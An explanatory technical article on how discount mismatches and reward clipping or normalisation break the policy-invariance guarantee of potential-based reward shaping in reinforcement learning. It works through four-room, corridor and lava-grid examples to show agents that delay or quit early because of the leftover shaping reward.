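# Discount mismatches and reward post-processing that break potential-based reward shaping

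## What potential-based shaping guarantees, and what the proof assumes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Many tasks give reward so rarely that the agent has little to learn from, so designers add a second reward to guide it. The agent may then become good at collecting the guiding reward and never do the task. Potential-based reward shaping is a way of constructing the guiding reward that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The proof assumes that the shaping formula uses one particular discount factor and that the learning algorithm receives the resulting reward unaltered. It does not cover code that drops the factor, uses a different one, or clips or rescales the reward afterwards. In those cases, the best behaviour under the modified reward can differ from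 the best behaviour in the task.

### Four rooms and an exit

Suppose a robot starts in room A of a ring of four rooms, A, B, C and D. In each room, it can stay or move to the next room, which from D is A. In D, it can also leave through an exit, which ends the episode (one run of the task) and gives a reward of 10. Every other action gives a reward of 0.

The robot's current room is the state, s, and the state after its next move is s′. Staying, going on and leaving are actions, a. The 10 is the task reward, r, which defines the problem before anyone adds guidance. The states, actions and task reward, together with a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another (all 0 or 1 in this building), make up a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

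The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …. With γ = 0.99, a robot that walks straight out gets a return of 0.99³ × 10, about 9.70, and one that does a lap first gets about 9.32. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In D, leaving has a Q-value of 10, staying for one step 9.90 and going round again about 9.61, so the best policy is to leave.

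An agent has to estimate these numbers from experience. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, starts with arbitrary guesses. After each move, it shifts its guess for Q(s, a) towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The γ in this target is the learner's discount.

A robot that wanders at random through four rooms soon finds the exit, but in larger tasks random wandering is less likely to reach the reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of robot arms that register a success only after reaching, grasping and placing in sequence. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents on a 9 × 9 grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. The only reward was at the goal on the far side.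 Without guidance, the agent learned not to die but couldn't find the gap. Of the late-training episodes that ran out of time, 88 per cent ended with the agent still on the near side of the lava.

The obvious remedy, rewarding progress, can make circling worth more than leaving. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each of the moves from A to B, B to C and C to D, and nothing for the move from D back to A. Walking out then earns about 12.7, while circling for ever earns about 75. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Khabibullaev and Dandekar deliberately reproduced the problem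 by giving a bonus for every reduction in straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for an increase. None of their 20 runs learned the task, and the trained policies looped in almost every test episode.

### The 1999 theorem

The bicycle's reward had no charge for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what the charge has to be. The designer assigns every state a number, its potential Φ(s), meant to express how promising the state is. On each move from s to s′ the agent then receives, on top of the task reward, the shaping term

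F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For any choice of potentials, r + F and r have the same optimal policies. This property is called policy invariance. Potentials can speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good they are. The formula is still in use. For example, the robot-manipulation method in *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) adds exactly this term to the environment's reward.

The theorem also has a converse. Ng and colleagues showed that any other kind of added term may lead to a worse policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also harmless.) So no other form of shaping is safe in every environment, but a particular wrong term may do no harm in a particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve the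 optimal policies of a given task, a larger set than those that are safe in every environment. A bug in the shaping code removes the guarantee but may not change the best policy, so one has to work out its effect case by case.

### Why the shaping terms cancel

Take an episode that visits the states s_0, s_1, up to s_T. The return discounts the reward of step t by γ^t, so the shaping terms contribute:

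```
step 0:      γΦ(s_1)    −  Φ(s_0)
step 1:      γ²Φ(s_2)   −  γΦ(s_1)
step 2:      γ³Φ(s_3)   −  γ²Φ(s_2)
...
step T−1:    γ^T Φ(s_T) −  γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))
```

The first entry of each line reappears with a minus sign as the second entry of the line below. Everything in between cancels, and the sum is

γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

This cancellation is called telescoping. The agent cannot influence Φ(s_0), because the start state is set before the agent acts. In a task that never ends, γ^TΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

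From here on, a terminal state, where an episode ends, has potential zero, whatever value the designer's heuristic would give it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that nonzero terminal potentials can reverse which exit is better. In the example, two exits have rewards of 0 and 100 and potentials of 1,000 and 10, so for every γ above 10/99 the shaped reward is higher for the exit with reward 0.

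When terminal states have zero potential, the discounted shaping rewards in any episode that reaches one sum to −Φ(s_0), whatever path the agent takes. If a time limit ends the episode at step T in a nonterminal state, the sum also includes that state's potential, weighted by γ^T. In the 324-step episodes of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, with γ = 0.99, that weight was about 0.04.

Now give the four rooms the potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3. One lap of the ring, from A back to A, passes through the potentials 0, 1, 2, 3, 0:

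| Move | Shaping term | Weight in the return | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 | 1 | 0.990000 |
| B to C | 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.970200 |
| C to D | 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97 | 0.9801 | 0.950697 |
| D to A | 0.99 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 0.970299 | −2.910897 |

The contributions add up to zero, but the four shaping terms without the weights add up to −0.06. The contributions cancel only if the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent receives the full −3.

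Over a loop of L steps that starts in D, the discounted shaping terms sum to (γ^L − 1)Φ(s_0), here about −0.12. This doesn't put circling at a disadvantage, because the shaping terms for every future from D eventually total −3. Leaving at once gives a shaping term of −3, since the exit has potential zero. Staying in D forever gives −0.03 per step, which sums to −3 when discounted at 0.99. Endless laps also total −3. Shaping therefore doesn't affect the choice between leaving, waiting and circling, which depends on the reward of 10 at the exit.

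### From returns to Q-values

If shaping adds −Φ(s) to the return of every future that begins in s, it must lower every Q-value in s by the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the Q-value under the shaped reward. In room D the three Q-values fall from 10, 9.90 and 9.61 to 7, 6.90 and 6.61. The subtracted number depends on the room and not on the action, so the ranking of the actions stays as it was.

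Klassen sets out the original proof, which doesn't go through whole episodes at all. It begins with the Bellman equation, the condition that correct Q-values satisfy (E stands for the average over possible next states):

```
Q(s,a)        = E[ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]
```

The second line subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. With Q′ = Q − Φ, the second line is the Bellman equation for a task with reward r + F. The discount matters in the cancellation between the γΦ(s′) in the shaping term and the −γΦ(s′) that arises when the learner discounts the value of the next state. The first γ is in the shaping code and the second is in the learning algorithm, but the proof uses the same symbol for both.

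Grześ also gives a proof based on a state's occupancy, which is the expected number of visits to it, with a visit at time t weighted by γ^t. A state's occupancy equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it. The flow is the sum, over all states, of each state's occupancy times the probability of moving from it to this one. When the shaping terms are weighted by these occupancies and added up, the γΦ(s′) parts contribute each state's potential times the difference between its occupancy and its starting probability. The −Φ(s) parts subtract each state's potential times its occupancy, leaving minus the average starting potential, which doesn't depend on the policy. This step again works because F uses the same γ as the flow equation. With the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which Grześ names as an alternative that lacks the general guarantee, invariance would depend on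 the transition probabilities of the particular environment.

The shift by Φ(s) holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays within the same margin of optimal. The advantage of an action (its Q-value minus the value of the state) doesn't change, as the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out. The shift also explains why a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts from Q-values raised by the potential, which Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

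The guarantee does not cover behaviour during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the exact formula with two potentials. The first, based on the shortest path around the obstacles, raised the average success rate over training on the lava grid from 0.56 to 0.84. The second, based on straight-line distance, brought no detectable gain, and the share of early training episodes that ended in the lava rose from 0.225 to 0.533. Both potentials were negative, and lava was a terminal state with potential zero, so stepping into it halfway to the goal earned a shaping reward of about +0.5, compared with about +0.12 for the best step forward. Stepping into lava was never the best policy, and the theorem held throughout. Odd behaviour during training is therefore weak evidence of a bug in the shaping code.

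### The path of a reward

The derivations above assume that the shaping term uses the same γ as the learner and that the learner receives the sum r + F unaltered. Either assumption can fail without an error message, because a reward passes through several pieces of software, often written by different people, before it is used in an update. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's set-up is ordinary enough to illustrate that path. They train on grid tasks from the MiniGrid collection, using the Stable-Baselines3 implementation of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy directly) with default settings.

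1. **The environment produces r.** In these grids it is 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324) at the goal and 0 everywhere else. There is no shaping term yet to get wrong.

2. **The shaping code adds F.** This code commonly sits in a wrapper, a layer around the environment that alters its observations or rewards before the learner sees them. It looks up the potentials of s and s′ and multiplies Φ(s′) by whatever number the programmer wrote there. Call that number the shaping discount, g. The formula is correct only when g = γ, and γ is a setting of the learner, usually in another file. A programmer may leave g out, which amounts to g = 1, or may set it correctly and forget it when somebody later tunes γ.

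3. **Outer wrappers transform the sum.** From this point r and F are a single number, and any operation on it is post-processing. A wrapper that clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1 would turn the −3 between D and A into −1 and leave the other three moves of the lap alone. The order of the layers matters a good deal: place the same clip inside the shaping wrapper and it acts on r only, so that F gets through whole.

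4. **A normaliser rescales the sum.** The experiments used VecNormalize, a component that divides rewards by a running estimate of their scale. A fixed positive factor on the whole reward would be harmless, as Ng and colleagues showed, but this one moves as training goes on. PPO relies on a critic, which estimates the value V of each state, and on the critic's one-step errors, r + γV(s′) − V(s). If the critic's values fall by Φ, shaping leaves these errors exactly as they were. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that with VecNormalize in the path the equality is only approximate.

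5. **The learner builds its targets.** Here γ finally enters, 0.99 in these runs, as the factor on the estimated value of the next state. This is the number that g had to match three stages earlier. The wrapper's output alone can't reveal a mismatch, since a shaping term with g = 0.99 is correct for a learner at 0.99 and wrong for the same learner at 0.995.

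## The extra reward left over when the two discounts differ

Suppose the shaping code multiplies Φ(s′) by g while the learner discounts by γ. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) splits the resulting term into the correct one and a remainder:

```
gΦ(s′) − Φ(s)  =  [ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ]  +  (g − γ)Φ(s′)
```

The remaining term, (g − γ)Φ(s′), is the leftover reward. The agent receives it on every step, in proportion to the potential of the state it enters. In the four rooms, with g = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.01 for each step that ends in B, 0.02 for C and 0.03 for D.

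The part in square brackets telescopes as before. For an episode that reaches a terminal state, or one that never ends, this gives

```
shaped return  =  original return  −  Φ(s_0)
                  +  (g − γ) × [ Φ(s_1) + γΦ(s_2) + γ²Φ(s_3) + … ]
```

The Φ(s_0) term is the same for every policy, but the last line depends on which states the agent visits and how long it stays in them, and its terms don't cancel. With the correct shaping term, a lap of the ring from A back to A earned zero. Without γ, the four shaping terms are 1, 1, 1 and −3, and their discounted sum is about 0.059, which is 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 × 2 + 0.9801 × 3). A robot that circles forever collects a discounted total of about 1.50.

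*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines potential shaping relative to a given discount. A shaping term that is potential-based for one discount is equal, under any other discount, to a potential-based term plus some extra reward.

### Why the error is not small

A leftover of one hundredth of the potential looks like a rounding error. But a learner with γ = 0.99 gives substantial weight to about 100 future steps, and the leftover arrives on all of them. If the agent remains for ever in a state with potential K, the leftovers add up to

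(g − γ)K × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = K(g − γ)/(1 − γ).

When g = 1, the fraction is 1 for every γ below 1, so the total is K. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 doesn't change this total, because each leftover becomes a hundred times smaller while the effective number of steps becomes a hundred times larger.

Room D shows where the K comes from. Under the correct formula, leaving D and staying there forever both reduce the total reward by 3. If γ is missing, staying doesn't reduce it, but leaving still reduces it by 3.

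Other mismatches give other multiples of K:

| Shaping discount g | Learner's discount γ | Leftover per step, per unit of potential | Multiplier (g − γ)/(1 − γ) | Leftover total for staying in D for ever (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (γ omitted) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | −0.009 | −9 | −27 |

The last two rows use the same pair of discounts with the roles exchanged, but one error is ten times the size of the other. This is because the multiplier, which can be written as 1 − (1 − g)/(1 − γ), depends on the ratio of the discounts' distances from 1, not on the difference between the discounts. If g is at most 1, the multiplier can never exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. For example, a shaping discount of 0.99 with a learner at 0.9999 gives −99. Raising the learner's γ without updating the shaping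 code can therefore do far more damage than leaving γ out of the shaping code entirely. The sign of the leftover reward determines whether the agent gains by delaying or by hurrying.

### When the best policy survives

If the learner uses γ = 1, as it does in episodic tasks it treats as undiscounted, omitting γ from the shaping code is correct and leaves no extra reward.

Short episodes also limit the harm. With γ omitted, n steps at potential K yield a leftover of K(1 − γⁿ). For γ = 0.99, that is about 0.10K after 10 steps, 0.63K after 100 and 0.96K after 324. The leftover stays small relative to the potentials if episodes are much shorter than 1/(1 − γ) steps, but this must hold for the longest episode the agent could bring about, not just for successful ones. A time limit helps only if the learner treats it as a real ending. Many learners instead add the estimated value of the last state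 when time runs out, so they value waiting as if it could continue forever.

For longer episodes, one can compare the leftover with the task reward. Let m and M be the lowest and highest potentials, counting the zero at terminal states, and treat a finished episode as staying at potential zero from then on. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). Whatever the agent does, the sum Φ(s_1) + γΦ(s_2) + … must then lie between m/(1 − γ) and M/(1 − γ). The leftovers of two policies can therefore differ by at most

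|g − γ|/(1 − γ) × (M − m).

The starting potential is the same for both policies, so it drops out of the comparison. If one policy beats the other in the task by more than this amount, it also scores higher under the faulty reward.

A finite Markov decision process with a discount below 1 always has an optimal policy that takes the same action every time it visits a given state, so the best policy only needs to be compared with others of that kind. In the four rooms, only one such policy gets the robot from A to the exit, and it earns 9.70. All the others earn nothing. Omitting γ gives a bound of 3, which is smaller than this gap, so the bug is harmless here. If the designer multiplies the potentials by four, to 0, 4, 8 and 12, the bound rises to 12 and no longer guarantees that the best policy survives. The best policy does change in this case, because under the faulty reward, walking to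 D and staying there forever earns 11.88, while walking out earns 9.94.

The bound also limits how much task reward an agent can lose. A policy that is optimal under the faulty reward must make up any lost task reward with leftover reward, and it cannot make up more than the bound. With typical numbers, this limit offers little protection. The potentials that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used start at −1 and reach 0 at the goal, where the task reward is at most 1. If they had dropped γ from the formula, the bound would have been at least 1, so it would not have ruled out losing the entire task reward.

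The best policy can stay the same even when the gap is smaller than the bound. In the last row of the table, the bound for the four rooms is 27, far above any return in the task, but leaving is still best because the negative leftover makes waiting in D less attractive.

### No discount is close enough for every potential

The bound shrinks as g approaches γ, but it grows with the potentials. Two papers on inverse reinforcement learning show that a difference between the discounts can be unsafe however small it is. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent was pursuing from its behaviour. It has to assume a discount, which may differ from the one the agent used.

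In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied what happens when the assumed discount, γ₁, differs from the discount used to evaluate policies, γ₂. Shaping with γ₁ doesn't change the optimal behaviour of an agent that discounts by γ₁, so an observer who assumes γ₁ cannot tell a reward function from a shaped version of it. The question is whether the two versions also have the same optimal policies under γ₂.

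The proof uses a potential that equals X in one state and zero everywhere else. The state has to be one that the agent can enter more or less often by choosing its policy. Such a state exists unless the actions make no difference anywhere. Let n be the discounted number of times a policy enters the state and p the probability of starting there. The shaping then changes the policy's return by

X × n × (γ₁ − γ₂) − pX.

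(The paper prints the last sign as a plus, but this error doesn't affect the argument because pX is the same for all policies.) This is the leftover formula again, with γ₁ as the shaping discount and γ₂ as the learner's. Because n varies between policies, a large enough X, positive or negative, makes a suboptimal policy optimal. So whenever the two discounts differ and actions matter in the environment, some potential changes the best policy.

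Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate this with three states. The agent can go from the first to the last directly or through the middle one. If the middle state has a potential of x, the detour earns γ₁x on the way in and loses x on the way out, which changes its value under γ₂ by (γ₁ − γ₂)x. If γ₁ is 0.991, γ₂ is 0.99 and the direct route is better by 1 before shaping, any x above 1,000 makes the detour better.

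The 2022 paper said that nearly equal discounts would presumably lead to similar policies. The 2024 paper tested that idea with a measure of distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For almost all pairs, the distance is close to 0.5. If the assumed discount is even slightly wrong, the method cannot guarantee that the inferred reward is within any distance below 0.5 of the true one.

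This is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones in which a very large potential outweighs the task reward. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of rewards might make it less severe. In an example from their earlier paper, the discount doesn't affect which policies are optimal if only one transition carries reward. Shaping puts reward on many transitions, so that exception doesn't apply here. The difference g − γ is not very informative by itself, but someone who writes shaping code, unlike someone who infers rewards, knows the potential and can put its range directly into the bound.

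### Why anyone would leave γ out

Some programmers simply forget it. Another likely reason, though this is an inference from the numbers and not something designers are on record as saying, is that the correct term looks wrong when one inspects it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split it into two parts:

```
γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)  =  [ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ]  +  (γ − 1)Φ(s′)
                       progress          per-step term
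```

The per-step term is the leftover for g = 1 with its sign reversed. Leaving out γ removes the per-step term and keeps the progress, which is what most people imagine a progress reward to be.

With positive potentials the per-step term is a charge. An agent that stands still pays (1 − γ)Φ, and one that advances can end up paying too. As Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out, a gain of δ in potential earns a negative shaping reward whenever

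δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ.

In a corridor of rooms with potentials 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 200, and with γ = 0.99, the step from 98 to 99 earns 0.01, the step from 99 to 100 earns nothing, and every later step towards the goal earns a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko write that this problem is more likely at low potentials, but their own inequality implies that it is more likely at high ones. The plain difference in potential gives +1 for every step forward, −1 for every step back and 0 for standing still, so someone who prints out both could understandably keep the plain difference.

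Negative potentials turn the penalty into a bonus. The better of the two potentials in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments is −b/B, where b is the length of the shortest path to the goal and B is that length at the start. The per-step term is then 0.01 × b/B. The agent receives this bonus even when it turns on the spot or bumps into a wall, and the bonus is larger the further the agent is from the goal.

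Over whole episodes the impression gets worse, because training logs usually show the plain sum of the rewards without discounting. For the correct term, the plain sum over T steps is

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) + (1 − γ) × [ −Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_2) − … − Φ(s_T) ],

and with negative potentials the last part keeps growing for as long as the episode lasts. Compare an agent that stays at the start for all 324 steps with one that reaches the goal in 20:

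| Sum of the correct shaping terms | Waits at the start for 324 steps | Reaches the goal in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted, as in a log | 3.24 | about 1.1 |
| Discounted, as in the learner's objective | about 0.96 | 1 |

Judging by the log, shaping appears to reward the agent about three times as much for doing nothing as for reaching the goal. In the objective, waiting earns slightly less than reaching the goal, even without the task reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw this pattern in real runs. On a grid with an ordinary wall in place of lava, and with the agent's view reduced to 5 × 5 cells, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. In those runs, episodes that timed out collected an undiscounted total of 2.51 to 2.77, while episodes that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14, including the task reward. The per-step term may not fully explain these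 failures, since some runs still failed after the researchers shifted the potential to reverse that term's sign.

The faulty term looks fine in the log because, without γ, its undiscounted sum is Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), which is 1 for the agent that reaches the goal and 0 for the one that waits. A programmer who judges by undiscounted totals will tend to accept this term and reject the correct formula.

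### Shifting the potential instead

A designer can remove the penalty for standing still without changing γ by shifting all nonterminal potentials by the same constant. The shaping term remains potential-based, so the guarantee still holds. In the four rooms, subtracting 3 gives potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0. Neither staying in D nor leaving it now incurs a shaping penalty, and the three Q-values in D keep the same order.

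Müller and Kudenko propose such a shift and derive how large it should be. They start from the first update in Q-learning, with every guess set to the same value, Q_init. The update moves the guess for the chosen action towards R′ + γQ_init, where R′ is the shaped reward, so the guess goes up only if R′ is greater than (1 − γ)Q_init. For useful guidance, a step to a higher potential should raise the guess, a step to a lower one should reduce it, and standing still should not raise it. Whether this happens depends on the initial guesses and the task's ordinary reward per step, as well as the potential. In one of their examples, a 25 × 25 grid, they used the ideal potential, which is the true value of each state, but the agent still didn't converge within 100,000 steps if its guesses started at 1 or at −1.

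Their remedy is to replace the potential of every nonterminal state by

Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r,

where r here stands for the ordinary reward per step. This adds b to the shaping reward of each step that doesn't end the episode, since γb/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b. The effects of the initial guesses and of the step reward then cancel, and the sign of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) alone decides whether the guess goes up or down.

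They tested the shift on three tasks:

- **Grid with a reward only at the goal.** They tried initial guesses of −1, 0 and 1 with γ = 0.95. In each case, only the shift that the formula prescribes led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps.
- **Mountain Car.** A car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, at a cost of 1 per step. Here they used DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, the value that offsets the step cost, gave the best policies.
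- **Cart Pole.** The agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step. Any b of zero or below brought faster learning and a better policy than training without shaping, and any positive b led to almost no success. Beyond its sign, the value of b made little difference.

The main drawback appears at the end of an episode. Terminal potentials have to stay at zero, so they cannot be shifted with the others, and the reward for the last step changes by b/(1 − γ). With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, as in Mountain Car, the agent gets an extra 100 for ending the episode. In theory this is harmless if the only way to finish is to reach the goal, and in Mountain Car it did no visible damage. On a version of the grid with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and initial guesses of 0, the extra was 20. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when time ran out, so the agent received the 20 there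 too. In some runs, the agent kept returning to where an earlier episode had timed out and never learned to reach the goal within the training budget. In others, it learned very quickly. Müller and Kudenko consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks in which it matters which terminal state the agent reaches.

Adding b to every reward without changing the potentials, as an earlier method discussed by Müller and Kudenko does, gives the same result on ordinary steps as shifting the potentials. On the last step, however, it omits the correction of b/(1 − γ), so the constant can change the best policy. The shift therefore belongs in the potential function, with terminal states excluded.

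Nor can a shift give every step the right sign. Lower the corridor's potentials by 200, so that they run from −200 to 0, and every step forward earns a positive reward. But so does every step backward from a potential below −99. Müller and Kudenko show that a linear scale of potentials always leaves some small changes with the wrong sign. They therefore ran their experiments with an exponential scale, using 32 to the power of Φ as the potential, with Φ between 0 and 1. The shaping reward for a gain of δ is then

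(γ × 32^δ − 1) × 32^Φ(s),

whose sign depends on δ and not on where the agent is. With γ = 0.99, any gain above about 0.003 earns a positive reward and every loss a negative one. This holds only if the initial guesses and the step reward already cancel.

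## When the leftover reward makes an agent delay or hurry

The leftover reward, (g − γ)Φ(s′) on each step, can be positive or negative. When it is positive, every further step brings the agent a little extra, so delay pays. When it is negative, every further step costs a little, and the agent gains by ending the episode early, even if that means a worse ending. The sign depends on which discount is larger and on the sign of the potential:

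| Discounts | Potential | Leftover per step | Effect | Where the effect is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g > γ (for example, γ omitted) | Positive, rising towards the goal | Positive | Delay | Near the goal |
| g > γ | Negative, such as minus the distance to the goal | Negative | Hurry | Far from the goal |
| g < γ | Positive, rising towards the goal | Negative | Hurry | Near the goal |
| g < γ | Negative, such as minus the distance to the goal | Positive | Delay | Far from the goal |

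If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the effect shrinks to zero as the agent approaches the goal. A potential that is negative in some states and positive in others can make the agent both hurry and delay. If γ is omitted, the agent hurries out of the negative region and then lingers in the positive one.

This applies to tasks in which the agent can influence when the episode ends. In a task that never ends, every policy takes the same number of steps, and only differences between potentials matter. A shaping discount that is too high then makes the agent favour states with high potential, while one that is too low makes it favour states with low potential, which the designer wanted it to leave.

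### Waiting beside the goal

Suppose a programmer has left γ out of the shaping code, and the agent is in a state with potential K, next to a goal with task reward R. If the agent finishes, it gets R plus a shaping term of 0 − K, for a total of R − K. If it waits, the shaping term is K − K = 0, so waiting forever earns 0. When K exceeds R, the total for finishing is negative, so the agent never finishes.

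Under exact shaping, an agent that waits forever earns −K, as in room D. An agent that finishes earns R − K, which is R more, however large K is.

An agent that climbs from potential zero to potential K collects K in shaping rewards on the way and loses K when it finishes. Discounting shrinks that loss the longer the agent waits. The correct formula cancels this advantage by subtracting (1 − γ)K for each step the agent stays at potential K. Without γ in the formula, waiting has no penalty, and if K exceeds the goal reward R, the agent does best never to finish. With R = 10, K = 12 and a learner's discount of 0.99, finishing now earns −2, finishing after 100 steps earns −0.73, and never finishing earns 0.

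A deadline doesn't change the threshold. If K is greater than R, waiting n steps before finishing earns γⁿ(R − K), which is better than R − K for every n. An agent that can observe the time remaining would therefore wait until the last moment to enter the goal. Its success rate would look normal, so the problem would show up only in its episode lengths.

For other shaping discounts, each step of waiting earns (g − 1)K, and waiting for ever earns −K(1 − g)/(1 − γ). This is more than R − K when

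K(g − γ)/(1 − γ) > R.

With γ = 0.99, a shaping discount of 0.995 makes the agent wait if K is more than twice R. A shaping discount of 0.999 makes it wait if K exceeds R by more than about 11 per cent.

Ng and colleagues recommended the true value of each state as a particularly good potential. Next to the goal, the true value is R, so this choice sets K equal to R. If γ is omitted, the agent then has no reason to prefer finishing to waiting, and any overestimate of the value there makes waiting better.

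A limit that Müller and Kudenko derived for a different purpose also prevents this. They wanted the first Q-learning update to raise the value estimate for reaching the goal and lower it for any other ending. If the estimates start at zero and the only task reward is at the goal, the potentials must lie between zero and the goal reward. This keeps K below R, so an agent next to the goal will finish even without γ, provided g is at most 1. Faulty shaping can remove the incentive to finish, but Müller and Kudenko point out that exact shaping cannot create it, so it has to come from the task reward.

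### Quitting before the goal

Now suppose the shaping code multiplies by 0.99 and somebody has raised the learner's discount to 0.999. The agent can quit at once for a task reward of 0, or it can take 100 steps at potential K to a goal worth 1. Ninety-nine of those steps end in a state with potential K, and the hundredth ends at the goal, where the potential is zero. The correct part of the shaping contributes −K to both choices and drops out of the comparison. For going on, this leaves

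```
goal reward:    0.999^99 × 1                            ≈   0.906

leftovers:     −0.009K × (1 + 0.999 + … + 0.999^98)
            =  −0.009K × (1 − 0.999^99) / 0.001         ≈  −0.849K
```

and for quitting it leaves 0. The agent quits once 0.849K is greater than 0.906, which happens when K exceeds about 1.07. Under exact shaping, going on would win by 0.906 for any K.

The threshold depends heavily on the length of the route. K must exceed about 12.3 for a goal 10 steps away, but only about 0.065 for a goal 1,000 steps away. A designer who tests the shaping on a small version of a task may therefore miss the problem.

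The agent may prefer an immediate ending even when it carries a penalty. With K = 3, the leftover rewards on the 100-step route lower the return by about 2.55, so the agent gets a higher return from any immediate ending with a penalty of less than about 1.64. If that ending is a crash, the agent will look reckless, although it is correctly maximising the reward it receives.

### Why the same bug can look lazy or reckless

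Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, where the shortest-path potential runs from −1 to 0, can illustrate both delaying and hurrying, although their code used the correct formula.

Suppose first that the shaping formula had omitted γ. An agent that stood at the start for all 324 steps would have earned a discounted shaping total of 0, while one that walked halfway and stepped into the lava on the seventh step would have earned about 0.96. (With the correct formula, the totals are 0.96 and 1, respectively.) Reaching the goal would still have been best, but an agent that hadn't yet found the gap would have done much better by dying than by continuing to search.

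If they had instead kept 0.99 in the shaping code and raised the learner's discount to 0.999, the best policy would have been to stay at the start. That would have earned about 2.77, while reaching the goal in 20 steps would have earned about 2.0, including the task reward.

How the agent's behaviour looks also depends on how an episode can end. An agent that hurries to end the episode looks efficient if reaching the goal is the only way to do so, but reckless if falling into lava also ends it. An agent that delays looks lazy in a maze but skilful at balancing a pole. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate experts, similarly points out that a related bias produces spuriously high scores on tasks it happens to suit.

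When the discounts differ, adding a constant c to every nonterminal potential can switch an agent between delaying and hurrying. The constant is harmless under exact shaping. It is also harmless in a task that never ends, even if the discounts differ, because every policy receives the same additional (g − γ)c on every step. But if the agent can end the episode, it receives that amount only until the episode ends, so the constant changes how much it gains or loses by staying.

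Take a corridor with a goal worth 1 at a distance of 20 steps, where the agent can also quit at any point for a task reward of 0. The learner's discount is 0.99. The figures below leave out −Φ(s_0), which is the same for every choice in a column:

| Choice | Correct shaping | γ omitted, Φ = −distance | γ omitted, Φ = 20 − distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the goal and finish | 0.83 | −0.96 | 2.51 |
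| Walk to the last state before the goal and wait for ever | 0 | −2.62 | 17.38 |

With minus distance as the potential, the agent quits immediately. If the designer adds 20 to the potential, the agent walks up to the goal and never enters. No constant makes it finish, because it quits when the constant is below about 2.6 and waits when it is above that. This happens because the potentials are far too large for a goal worth 1. If the designer divides them by 20, the agent finishes with or without the constant. With the constant, though, finishing is worth only 0.04 more than waiting, compared with 0.83 under correct shaping.

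*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a more general result for an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected reward. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death. If they are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Adding a constant to the rewards can switch the agent from one behaviour to the other, because death still counts as a reward of 0. Shaping similarly fixes the potential of terminal states at zero.

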